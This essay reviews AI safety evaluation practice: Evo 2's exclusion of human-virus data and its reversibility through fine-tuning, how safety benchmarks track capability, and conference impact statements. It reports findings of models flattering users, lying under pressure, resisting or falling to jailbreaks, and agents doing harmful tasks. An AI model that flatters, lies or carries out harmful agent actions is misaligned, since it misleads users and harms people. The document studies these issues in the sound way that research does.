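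Before training, Brixi and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Their stated aim was to keep an open model from spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease. They identify a harm and how it could come about, so the exclusion is more than a token measure. They say less about who might be involved, mentioning only "a broad range of actors" who might cause accidents or misuse the model.

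The exclusion also removes some harmless viruses and a few useful ones, such as those that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Researchers who work on these viruses may get less from Evo 2 as a result.

The model's public announcement makes the exclusion sound broader than the paper does. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, the scientists excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". Many such pathogens are bacteria, fungi or parasites, and the paper describes no exclusion for those. The announcement also says the scientists "ensured" that the model would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. In the paper, they "aimed to ensure" that the model did not spread a particular capability, and they warn that later training may get around the measure. The press office was probably just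 simplifying, but a simplification that makes a safeguard sound stronger is still safety-washing, and far more people read announcements than methods sections.

### Three tests, described without numbers

Brixi and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked. They first measured the model's perplexity, a score that rises as its predictions get worse, on 512-letter fragments from viruses on an official American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For DNA, a perfect predictor would score 1, and guessing evenly among the four letters would score 4. Perplexity was higher on the listed viruses than on harmless viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

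They then compared the model's scores for mutated proteins from human viruses with 18 sets of laboratory measurements and found no correlation. Finally, they gave the model part of a viral protein and checked how much of the rest it could reproduce, using random sequences for comparison. They described the results as "effectively random".

These tests are well chosen because they cover both prediction and design, and a failed exclusion would probably have shown up in at least one of them. But the results appear only as plots in the supplement, so a reader has to estimate how close the perplexity came to 4. The same supplement reports accuracy on human disease mutations to three decimal places for more than a dozen models. The researchers also don't say what result would have made them hold the weights back.

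The people who carried out Evo 2's safety and ethics investigation were well chosen. Three of the four came from a group of experts who, after the release of the first Evo model, had written about the need to govern such systems. But they are also co-authors on the Evo 2 paper, so their work was not an outside check.

The paper calls itself "one of the most comprehensive evaluative efforts" of its kind to date. That may well be true, but similar efforts are weak, and there is no standard to compare it with. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which covers the most advanced general models, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

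### How long the exclusion lasts

All three tests measure the model as it was released, but the researchers expect other people to change it. Dave Burke, the chief technology officer of Arc Institute, compares Evo 2 to the core of an operating system, with many applications built on top. The exclusion has to remain effective after those changes. The paper advises people to approach further training for specific tasks "with caution", but a malicious group won't follow that advice.

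A later evaluation, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that the effect of the exclusion is at least partly reversible after release.

The exclusion still has some value, but how much depends on who has the weights. Brixi and colleagues don't list the possible users, but a rough list might look like this.

| Who has the weights | What the exclusion does |
|---|---|
| Someone with no training in biology | Very little, since they could hardly use a sequence anyway |
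| A biologist with a harmless project | Makes it less likely that the model will produce part of a dangerous virus by accident |
| A malicious user who runs the model as released | Weakens the model's help with the excluded viruses |
| A malicious group able to modify the model | Delays them at best |

The paper provides good evidence about people who use the model without modifying it. Assessing the risk from a group with the skill to modify it would require comparing what that group could do with and without the model, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. People with that much expertise may need the model less, so it could add little to their abilities, but it could also add an alarming amount, and the three tests cannot settle which.

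An accurate one-sentence claim would be: "As released, the model performs poorly on viruses that infect humans, but people who train it further may be able to change that." Brixi and colleagues say nearly this in their discussion. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), mentions the full release of weights, code and data but not the exclusion.

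### How many biological models describe a safeguard

Evo 2 is unusual among biological AI models in having a safeguard. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that 3% of 375 such models had any safeguards. Its newer survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds documented safeguards for 3.2%. Because the samples are different, the similar figures don't show that practice stayed the same.

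The newer figure also combines two very different groups. In the sample, 95% of the large general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the other models. That 1.4% is about 17 models, and developers filtered the training data for roughly six of them, as Evo 2's developers did. Pre-release testing for dangerous abilities is also rare, reported for 2.3% of all models.

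Epoch AI counts only concrete actions taken to reduce misuse or biological hazards as safeguards. Removing dangerous sequences from the training data for safety reasons counts, but removing low-quality ones doesn't. Acknowledging a risk or stating that the benefits outweigh it doesn't count either. Epoch AI did not assess whether any safeguard works, and it warns against treating the presence of one as evidence that a model cannot be used for harm.

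The count may be a little low. A language model extracted the safeguards from the papers, and people checked every entry where it had found one. They also reviewed 72 notable models by hand. For the other models, nobody checked the entries where the language model had found nothing, so the checks were better at catching wrongly recorded safeguards than missed ones. The survey would also miss a safeguard that developers described only on a website.

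A more serious difficulty is that there is no obvious target to compare the 1.4% with. The survey includes models for designing drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes, and many of these models may create no specific route to serious harm and so need no safeguard. A more useful figure would be the share of models with a plausible route to harm whose developers did something about it. Epoch AI considers models that predict pathogen properties particularly relevant, but its report gives no separate safeguard rate for them.

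### Saying that the benefits outweigh the risks

Zhang and colleagues write in the ethics statement of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that the benefits of their research "outweigh the risks". The system edits coding agents, so it falls outside Epoch AI's survey, but under the survey's definition this sentence would count as a justification, not a safeguard.

The claim might still be true. To support it, the researchers would have to compare the full release with a more limited one, such as publishing the paper and the logs but not the best agent. For a single kind of harm, the full release is the better choice if

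Δ*B* > Δ*p* × *H*

Here Δ*B* is the extra benefit of the full release, Δ*p* is how much it raises the chance of the harm, and *H* is the size of the harm in the same units as the benefit. Nobody can estimate these values precisely, and the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. But the formula states the quantities that the word "outweigh" leaves out.

The researchers could make a rough version of this comparison for a coding agent. To show benefit, they could list projects by other teams that needed the code and not just the paper. To measure the added risk, they could give the same malicious requests to their best agent and to coding agents that anyone can already download, and report how much more of the harmful work theirs completes. They mention one system, developed at about the same time, that also rewrites its own code. If similar tools were already freely available, the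 release added little risk but also less benefit, so the comparison needs to include both.

The formula allows a much smaller increase in risk for a model that might help someone cause an epidemic. If the harm would be a million times as large as the benefit, release has to raise the chance of that harm by less than one in a million. No test of a model can measure a difference that small, so the developer has to argue from the routes to harm and from what people could do without the model. A bare statement about benefits is weakest in such cases, when readers most need the reasoning.

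The same statement's promises about the code release are better than the claim about benefits because they describe actions. Anyone who installs the code can check the default sandbox, but it is harder to verify that components with elevated system access were left out. The paper's abstract says "All code is open-sourced", which seems to conflict with a promise to leave some of it out. Perhaps no component needed removing, or perhaps "all" means all but the risky parts. Readers can't tell from the public code unless they know what was there before. A short list of the removed components, with a reason for each, would clear this up without publishing any of them.

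Even if Zhang and colleagues fully kept both promises, this would mainly protect honest users from accidents, because anyone who wants to misuse the agent can switch off the sandbox.

### The case for open release

Openness also has safety benefits. Brixi and colleagues argue that open models let other researchers interrogate, reproduce and build on the work. For example, outsiders could later evaluate how durable Evo 2's exclusion was only because they had the model. If the developers had withheld the weights, the public would have had only the original three tests, which were more reassuring than the later evaluation.

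Researchers have also used Evo 2 in designing bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics are becoming less able to cure. It gives good reasons to continue the research, but asks whether safeguards are developing fast enough.

A developer can also make a partial release. Epoch AI removed the information on safeguards from its database before publishing it, and researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it. The report doesn't give the reason, but a list of unprotected models would presumably help people find one. The public still gets the totals, which are enough for most readers.

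Universities build most of the models in the survey, and small laboratories can fairly complain that a group with two doctoral students cannot hire a team of testers as OpenAI can. If every paper needed an analysis as extensive as Evo 2's, some groups would stop releasing their models, and others would copy a paragraph from another paper.

Part of the answer is for the developers of widely used base models to do most of the safety analysis. In the survey, 253 models are adapted from an existing one, 58 of them from a single family of protein models called ESM-2, so a thorough analysis of one base model could serve dozens of later papers. A laboratory that adapts the model would then have to explain only what its own training changed. It would still have to do this because further training can weaken the base model's safeguards.

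But a laboratory's size is a poor guide to the risk. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological models depends more on good data than on computing power, and that computing power may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. A small model that predicts how easily a virus spreads could therefore deserve more scrutiny than a huge one that designs enzymes for detergent. Its developers could write two pages on who might misuse it and how much it would help them, then ask a biosecurity expert to read them. This would take days and must be done before the weights are public.

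## Can a capability gain be presented as a safety result?

Suppose a company trains a larger model and gives it a quiz on common misconceptions. The old model got 55% of the answers right and the new one gets 70%, so the company announces that the new model is more truthful. The announcement is accurate, but the score may have risen only because the new model knows more.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues ran the first large test of how often safety benchmarks allow capability gains to be announced as safety results. They were looking for differential safety progress, their term for technical improvements that raise a system's safety more than its other properties. Researchers had mostly argued in the abstract about which topics offer it. Ren and colleagues found plausible arguments on both sides for several topics and took measurements instead.

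### From twelve tests to one score

They started with twelve benchmarks of general ability, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They collected scores for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which were also trained to follow instructions. They analysed the two groups separately.

The scores form a benchmark matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, so *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then combine each row into a single capability score:

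capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

The weights *w* make up the first principal component (PC₁), the set of weights that spreads the models' combined scores most widely when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In practice, a benchmark gets a larger weight if its scores rise and fall with those of most other benchmarks. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, one of the researchers says a plain average would probably have given similar results.

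The component explains 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. If scores on the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would explain only about 8% in a large sample. One number therefore captures most of the differences in general ability.

The capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is the Spearman rank correlation, across models, between its scores and the capability scores. Ren and colleagues first flip any score where a lower number means a safer model. Spearman's measure, *ρ*, uses only the order of the models. Without ties, the formula is

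*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ren and colleagues write *ρ* as a percentage. A correlation of 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite.

### Five invented models

The table has five invented models and two invented safety tests. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest score.

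| Model | Capability score | Misconceptions quiz | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 (1) | 35 (1) | 62 (4) |
| B | −1 (2) | 48 (3) | 40 (1) |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 45 (2) | 71 (5) |
| D | 2 (4) | 60 (4) | 55 (2) |
| E | 4 (5) | 71 (5) | 58 (3) |

On the quiz, only B and C are out of order, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, or 90%. On the honesty test, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 22, so *ρ* = 1 − 132/120 = −0.10, or −10%.

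A company that builds a more capable model F can expect a better quiz score without trying for one, but it has no such reason to expect a better honesty score, so an improvement in honesty would be more interesting. Five models are far too few for a real study, though, because a random order on the quiz would still give a correlation of 90% or more one time in 24.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

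Ren and colleagues set a reference point for a high correlation by comparing the capability benchmarks with one another, and found an average correlation of 67.5% among chat models. They treat correlations below 40% as low. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capabilities.

They looked first at alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7%. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people choose between answers from two anonymous models. These correlations are unsurprising because people generally prefer competent answers. The table adds some of the highest, lowest and most negative results from the rest of the paper.

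| Benchmark or score | What earns a high score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising unusually difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Brier score | Giving high probabilities to correct exam answers | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
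| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Being as confident as one is accurate | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

ImageNet-A and the two calibration scores are compared with accuracy on a related task instead of the capability score. The ImageNet-A comparison also uses a separate set of image-recognition models.

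The last row was almost certain to be negative because WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so a model that knows more biology gets a lower score. The sycophancy result is more informative because the more capable chat models flattered their users more, even though nothing in the scoring forces capable models to do so.

Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a capability score as a safety metric for its Gemma models. The score came from BBQ, a test of social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. In the other kind, the passage does contain the answer, so the question mostly tests reading. Google DeepMind reported results on this second kind, which Ren and colleagues use as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. They found that scores on it had a 76.8%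 correlation with capability.

### Two scores for the same property

The gap between the two calibration scores shows how much can depend on a formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Let *c* be a model's stated confidence in its chosen answer and *p* the share of such answers that are right. In a simplified form, the Brier score averages

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

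and a lower result is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a good model gets more answers right, however well it judges its own confidence.

A cautious model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term is calibration error. An overconfident model that gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score even though one in ten of its answers is wrong.

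RMS calibration error is the square root of the averaged first term alone. It is 0 for the cautious model and 0.1 for the overconfident one, which ranks them correctly. Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score may still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model. It is misleading when a developer uses it to compare models of different ability.

### Safety properties that improve with scale

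A property can matter for safety and still improve as models grow. If a larger model invents fewer drug doses, patients who rely on it are safer, however closely that improvement correlates with general capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they argue that because companies will build more capable models anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

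That is sensible advice for a field with limited money, but it assumes that the improvement will come in time. People use flawed models today, and many will keep using small ones because they are cheap. You also can't tell from a rank correlation whether any model is good enough. Model E, which scores highest on the invented quiz, still gets 29% of the questions wrong.

The figure of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. One of the benchmarks included is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with a correlation of 77.7%. Its creators thought it could support experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system whose work people can't fully check. Such an experiment might measure whether a non-expert with an AI assistant reaches the right answer. The correlation is based on how well models answer the questions alone, so it supports criticism of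 researchers who report GPQA accuracy as progress on oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight research is really capability research.

### The choice of models

A benchmark's capabilities correlation depends on which models are tested. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, it was −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models. Ren and colleagues found that their overall analysis did not change markedly between the two groups. That is a fair description of the strongest correlations, but the weak ones can change sign.

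The paper's tables give no margins of error. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 69%. The chat models weren't independent, since eight of them came from the Qwen1.5 family. The line at 40% is therefore a rough guide, and a benchmark at 35% may not differ from one at 45%.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* tested R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Each model's score was the share of harmless records it correctly called harmless. The correlation between this score and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on 20. If the study had stopped at nine, it could have confidently reported safety-washing.

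A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* noted that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. Scores on a safety benchmark could therefore correlate with capability because developers had worked on both. The commenter added that a researcher could artificially lower the correlation by choosing more models with strong safety training. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the correlation doesn't establish an intrinsic or causal link, and suggested comparing only models made with similar techniques.

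Successful safety work can even raise the correlation between safety scores and capability. If every developer adopts a safety method that works better on larger models, safety scores will start to rise with capability. The post's stated ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark measured only capability all along or that researchers have largely solved the safety problem. To tell which, a reader has to know how the developers trained the models.

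### A weak model can look safe

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't necessarily show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model recognises correlates only weakly with general knowledge, but a model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect score on this measure. The benchmark's official score, F1, instead rewards calling every record unsafe. Doing so earns 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

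An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a failed attempt counts as safe. A weak agent that tries to commit fraud but can't fill in the form gets the same score as one that refuses. A more capable agent may therefore score worse even if it is no more willing to do harm.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines the confusion of capability with safety in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general capability had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with one measure from the test but only 0.239 with a conditional safety score. The sample is small, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that researchers should score capability and safe behavior separately.

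A benchmark that is distinct from capability may also fail to predict the harm that matters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine existing metrics with the harmful behaviour that models developed during reinforcement learning. Only four had relevant correlations across the test settings, and two were model size and general capability. The others were sycophancy and Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals. The sycophancy result was robust in one of three settings.

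### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of Ren and colleagues' analysis on the leading models of 2026. The closest is a broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight for technical reasons, and checked whether tests of the same concept rank models similarly. Tests of different concepts should agree less.

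Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024. These results broadly support Ren and colleagues, but they partly reflect how little the safety tests agree with one another. Two good tests of "bias" may disagree because they measure different kinds of bias.

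Desai and colleagues criticize BBQ more strongly. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and they find that it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases. They argue that even the ambiguous questions require some reasoning. For example, if a passage states only that a man and a woman both go to the gym, a model may answer that the man is the strong one because it is biased, or because it fails to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Ren and colleagues had found low correlations for the ambiguous questions, so the two studies partly disagree about them.

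A test's format also matters. In one part of the study, benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that shared a concept did. TruthfulQA and ETHICS share a multiple-choice format with many capability tests, while jailbreak tests are graded on free text, so format could account for some of the contrast between them in Ren and colleagues' results. It can't account for all of it, since MT-Bench is also graded on free text and its scores still follow capability closely.

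### Benchmarks that report the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. They also ask researchers to design benchmarks whose scores don't correlate with capabilities, and developers to claim improved safety only when they have made differential progress.

A few benchmark papers have done something close to the first. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the 2024 paper, tests honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement, and then ask it about the same fact neutrally to find out what it believes. The model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true.

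Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A developer could hardly use this test to present a larger model as more honest. But the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition. Small models may seem more honest partly because they know less, which would make honesty's correlation with compute more negative. Readers can partly check this for leading models, because the researchers count their evasive answers and missing beliefs separately.

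*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which it uses as a measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, so researchers can evidently treat the same score as a measure of either safety or capability.

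These papers follow the spirit of the recommendation, but one uses training compute and the other uses a popularity rating instead of the principal component, so readers can't directly compare their results. A shared set of models and capability tests would fix this. Desai and colleagues have released data that other researchers could use for that purpose.

### Has a method added anything?

The capabilities correlation shows whether ordinary progress could explain a higher safety score. It doesn't show whether a particular method has made models safer, which requires comparing the method's results with what ordinary progress would have produced.

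The invented quiz can illustrate this. A straight line through the five models rises by about 4.4 quiz points for each unit of capability. A rough measure of the extra gain is

extra gain = Δ*S* − *k* × Δ*C*

where Δ*S* is the change in the safety score, Δ*C* is the change in the capability score, and *k* is the slope of the line. Suppose model F has a capability score of 5 and gets 75 on the quiz, four points more than model E. The extra gain is 4 − 4.4 × 1, or slightly below zero, so F is about as truthful as one would expect of a model that capable. Now suppose a research group applies a new training method to model C. Its quiz score rises from 45 to 57 and its capability score stays at 0.5. The extra gain is 12 points, and the group has good evidence of differential safety progress, even though the quiz has a correlation of 90% with capability.

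The slope matters because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change. If the five models' quiz scores ranged only from 70 to 71, a company would have almost nothing to advertise, even with a perfect correlation. Another commenter on the post raised this, and one of the researchers agreed that the spread of scores across models should count too.

A real comparison needs more than one model and more than one safety score. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A method that simply makes a model refuse more could therefore produce a large extra gain on the harmful-request score while making the model less useful. That loss might not show up in the capability score, since exam questions rarely provoke a refusal.

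The audit of agent benchmarks makes a related statistical adjustment for scores on MMLU and GPQA. After this adjustment, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Still, AgentHarm seems to provide information about safety that MMLU and GPQA do not.

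Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by testing the same model before and after applying each safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a norm would last. They say early image recognition research controlled for general ability when measuring robustness, but later researchers drifted back to scores that did not. They would rather build the control into the benchmark, as with RMS calibration error. Until more benchmarks do this, readers can check whether a developer reports a before-and-after comparison or only a new model's higher score.

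## Have required impact statements and peer review produced better analysis?

Conferences and journals are better placed than readers to demand evidence because they decide what to publish. Since 2020, the largest machine learning conferences have asked authors about the social consequences of their work, often in a short passage called an impact statement. Authors now write many more of these statements, but the evidence that this has changed their research is much weaker. Reviewers seem to get the most from authors when they ask for something specific before they approve the paper.

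### The 2020 experiment

In 2020, NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical. The conference gave little other guidance.

The conference's rules on rejection were confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the call for papers warned that the conference might reject a submission for ethical reasons, while an FAQ said it would not reject one solely because of its impact statement. Both could be true, since a conference can reject a harmful study without penalising a poorly written statement. But *Examining Responsibility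 and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) states that rejection on ethical grounds alone became possible only in 2021.

That doesn't fit the 2020 program chairs' own account, in which 13 papers went to newly added ethics advisers. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes. There were more than 9,000 submissions that year, so only about one paper in 700 went to the advisers, and authors had little to fear from a careless statement.

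### What the authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest were "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

About 10% of the papers effectively opted out. The share was 25% in theory and 2% in applications, roughly the pattern one would hope for. Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to decide whether it was an opt-out, but assumed that anything longer was a real attempt, so a long statement with no content would have counted as participation.

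They measured the balance between good and bad effects by counting words. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. A sentence such as "Our method could help doctors find tumours" describes a benefit without a synonym of "positive", so the statements may have leaned further toward benefits than the counts show. The word "safety" appeared 202 times in the whole collection, about half as often as "privacy".

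Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen impact statements. Efficiency was the most common impact they counted, appearing in 30% of the statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Efficiency usually meant that a method ran faster or needed fewer resources, and authors often didn't say who would be better or worse off. Statements that leave this out mostly repeat the paper's technical result.

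They don't give a figure for how many statements favoured benefits, but they describe a common pattern of listing benefits and adding a short caveat at the end. One paper closes with a warning that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses, followed by "Our work is no exception." The warning applies to every reinforcement learning paper, so readers learn nothing from it about this one.

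Other authors were much more specific about who might be harmed and how. One group explained that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies sampled them, and that this could widen health disparities. Another group, which had designed an algorithm to help plan the work of community health workers, warned that a worker's data entry error could lead to a wrong recommendation and that automated calls could replace some of the workers.

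The GPT-3 statement went further still, with detailed sections on misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors worked mainly on this analysis. It shows what a company can write when it has staff for the work, but OpenAI might have published the same analysis without a requirement.

In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, the vast majority said they had spent less than two hours on their impact statement. That is enough time to explain why a theorem is harmless, but too little to design and run a serious test of a safeguard. A statement written after the experiments can therefore usually only report precautions the authors had already taken.

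### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist. The conference still encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, but they could do so anywhere in the paper or leave the discussion out.

Liu and colleagues found such a discussion in 33% of that year's papers. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", then read 12 of the papers without a match and found no discussion in them. With a sample that small, up to 22% of the unmatched papers could plausibly still contain one, so the true share could be closer to half, which would still be a steep fall from 2020.

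They then analysed a random sample of 231 statements. Although NeurIPS had asked authors to focus on negative effects, 36% of the statements discussed positive ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five papers (2%) had put one into practice. One of the five reduced the environmental impact of training large neural networks by introducing a faster algorithm, which its authors would probably have wanted anyway. In another paper, the authors wrote that it "should be ensured" that nobody could use their method for anything with negative social impacts, but didn't say who should ensure this or how.

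The current checklist asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification, which can vary greatly in quality. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) answers "Yes" with a justification that mostly repeats the question. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, also answers "Yes", but its justification names the effects the paper discusses, including help for overworked reviewers and a possible change in the social contract behind peer review. A reader can look for those passages and judge them.

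*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that it briefly mentioned a benefit and "did not address any negative societal impacts". This is more useful than the first "Yes" because readers know exactly what is missing. A conference that counted only the "Yes" answers would give credit to the less useful one.

### Authors answer the question they get

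Music research offers an example of optional statements to compare with required ones. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of the 133 papers, 37 used it, and 29 of those discussed possible ethical consequences of the work. The other eight mostly reported approval from an ethics board.

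New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), another music conference, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 recent papers involving AI had one. Barnett and colleagues found most of these formulaic, with little beyond funding and the recruitment of participants. But NIME's instructions ask for funding sources, conflicts of interest and informed consent, so the authors were writing what they were asked for. The comparison suggests that authors rarely volunteer analysis that the instructions don't ask for. It doesn't show that requiring a statement makes people write badly.

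Formal compliance can be nearly complete. The natural language processing conferences ACL and EMNLP require a limitations section, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 papers, or 0.6%, lacked one. About half of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

| Conference | What it asked for | Papers that provided it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required statement on social consequences | About 90%, not counting opt-outs |
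| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged discussion of negative impacts | At least 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional page on ethics | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required statement, mainly on funding and consent | 98% |
| ACL and EMNLP, 2022 to 2025 | Required section on limitations | More than 99% |

Conferences can therefore get nearly everyone to write something, and they could ask harder questions, as some computer security conferences already do. Happe and Cito (2025) report in *Recognition Without Mitigation* that USENIX requires a titled ethics section that identifies the people affected, weighs benefits against harms and describes mitigations. All six security venues they compare can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules, but none requires every paper to discuss misuse.

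### A ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning still requires an impact statement, and its 2026 call for papers still supplies one that authors may copy word for word if their work's consequences are the familiar ones that come with advancing machine learning. The supplied statement is that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

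The sentence can be honest, because authors who have never thought about the question may sincerely feel that nothing needs highlighting. But it gives readers little information, because they can't distinguish a group that looked for risks and found none from a group that never looked. Someone proving a theorem could use it, and so could the four university researchers whose agent might delete other people's files. If it appears equally often in risky and harmless papers, its presence is no evidence about the risk.

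A better sentence needn't be longer. "We prove a bound and release no code or data" gives a reason that a reviewer can check.

No study seems to have counted how many papers use ICML's wording. A text search of the proceedings would give a rough answer, though it couldn't show how many of those papers needed to say more.

ICML warns authors that the ready-made sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. Reviewers can flag a paper under six headings: discrimination, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. None of ICML's examples for these headings involves an AI system that damages something during an experiment. A reviewer worried about the university researchers' agent would have to fit the concern under a heading such as privacy and security, where the example is about personal data.

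ICML's ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves, but the program chairs can do so in extreme cases. The 2026 form for ordinary reviewers, reprinted in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), includes a question about the work's societal impact and an instruction that authors should be rewarded, not punished, for openness about negative effects. The instruction is sensible, because authors who expect candour to get their paper rejected have a good reason to prefer the ready-made sentence.

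### What happens after a flag

Ethics reviewers can ask for more than a statement, and authors often agree. Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Whenever the authors replied, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One group promised to replace a dataset that an ethics reviewer had questioned.

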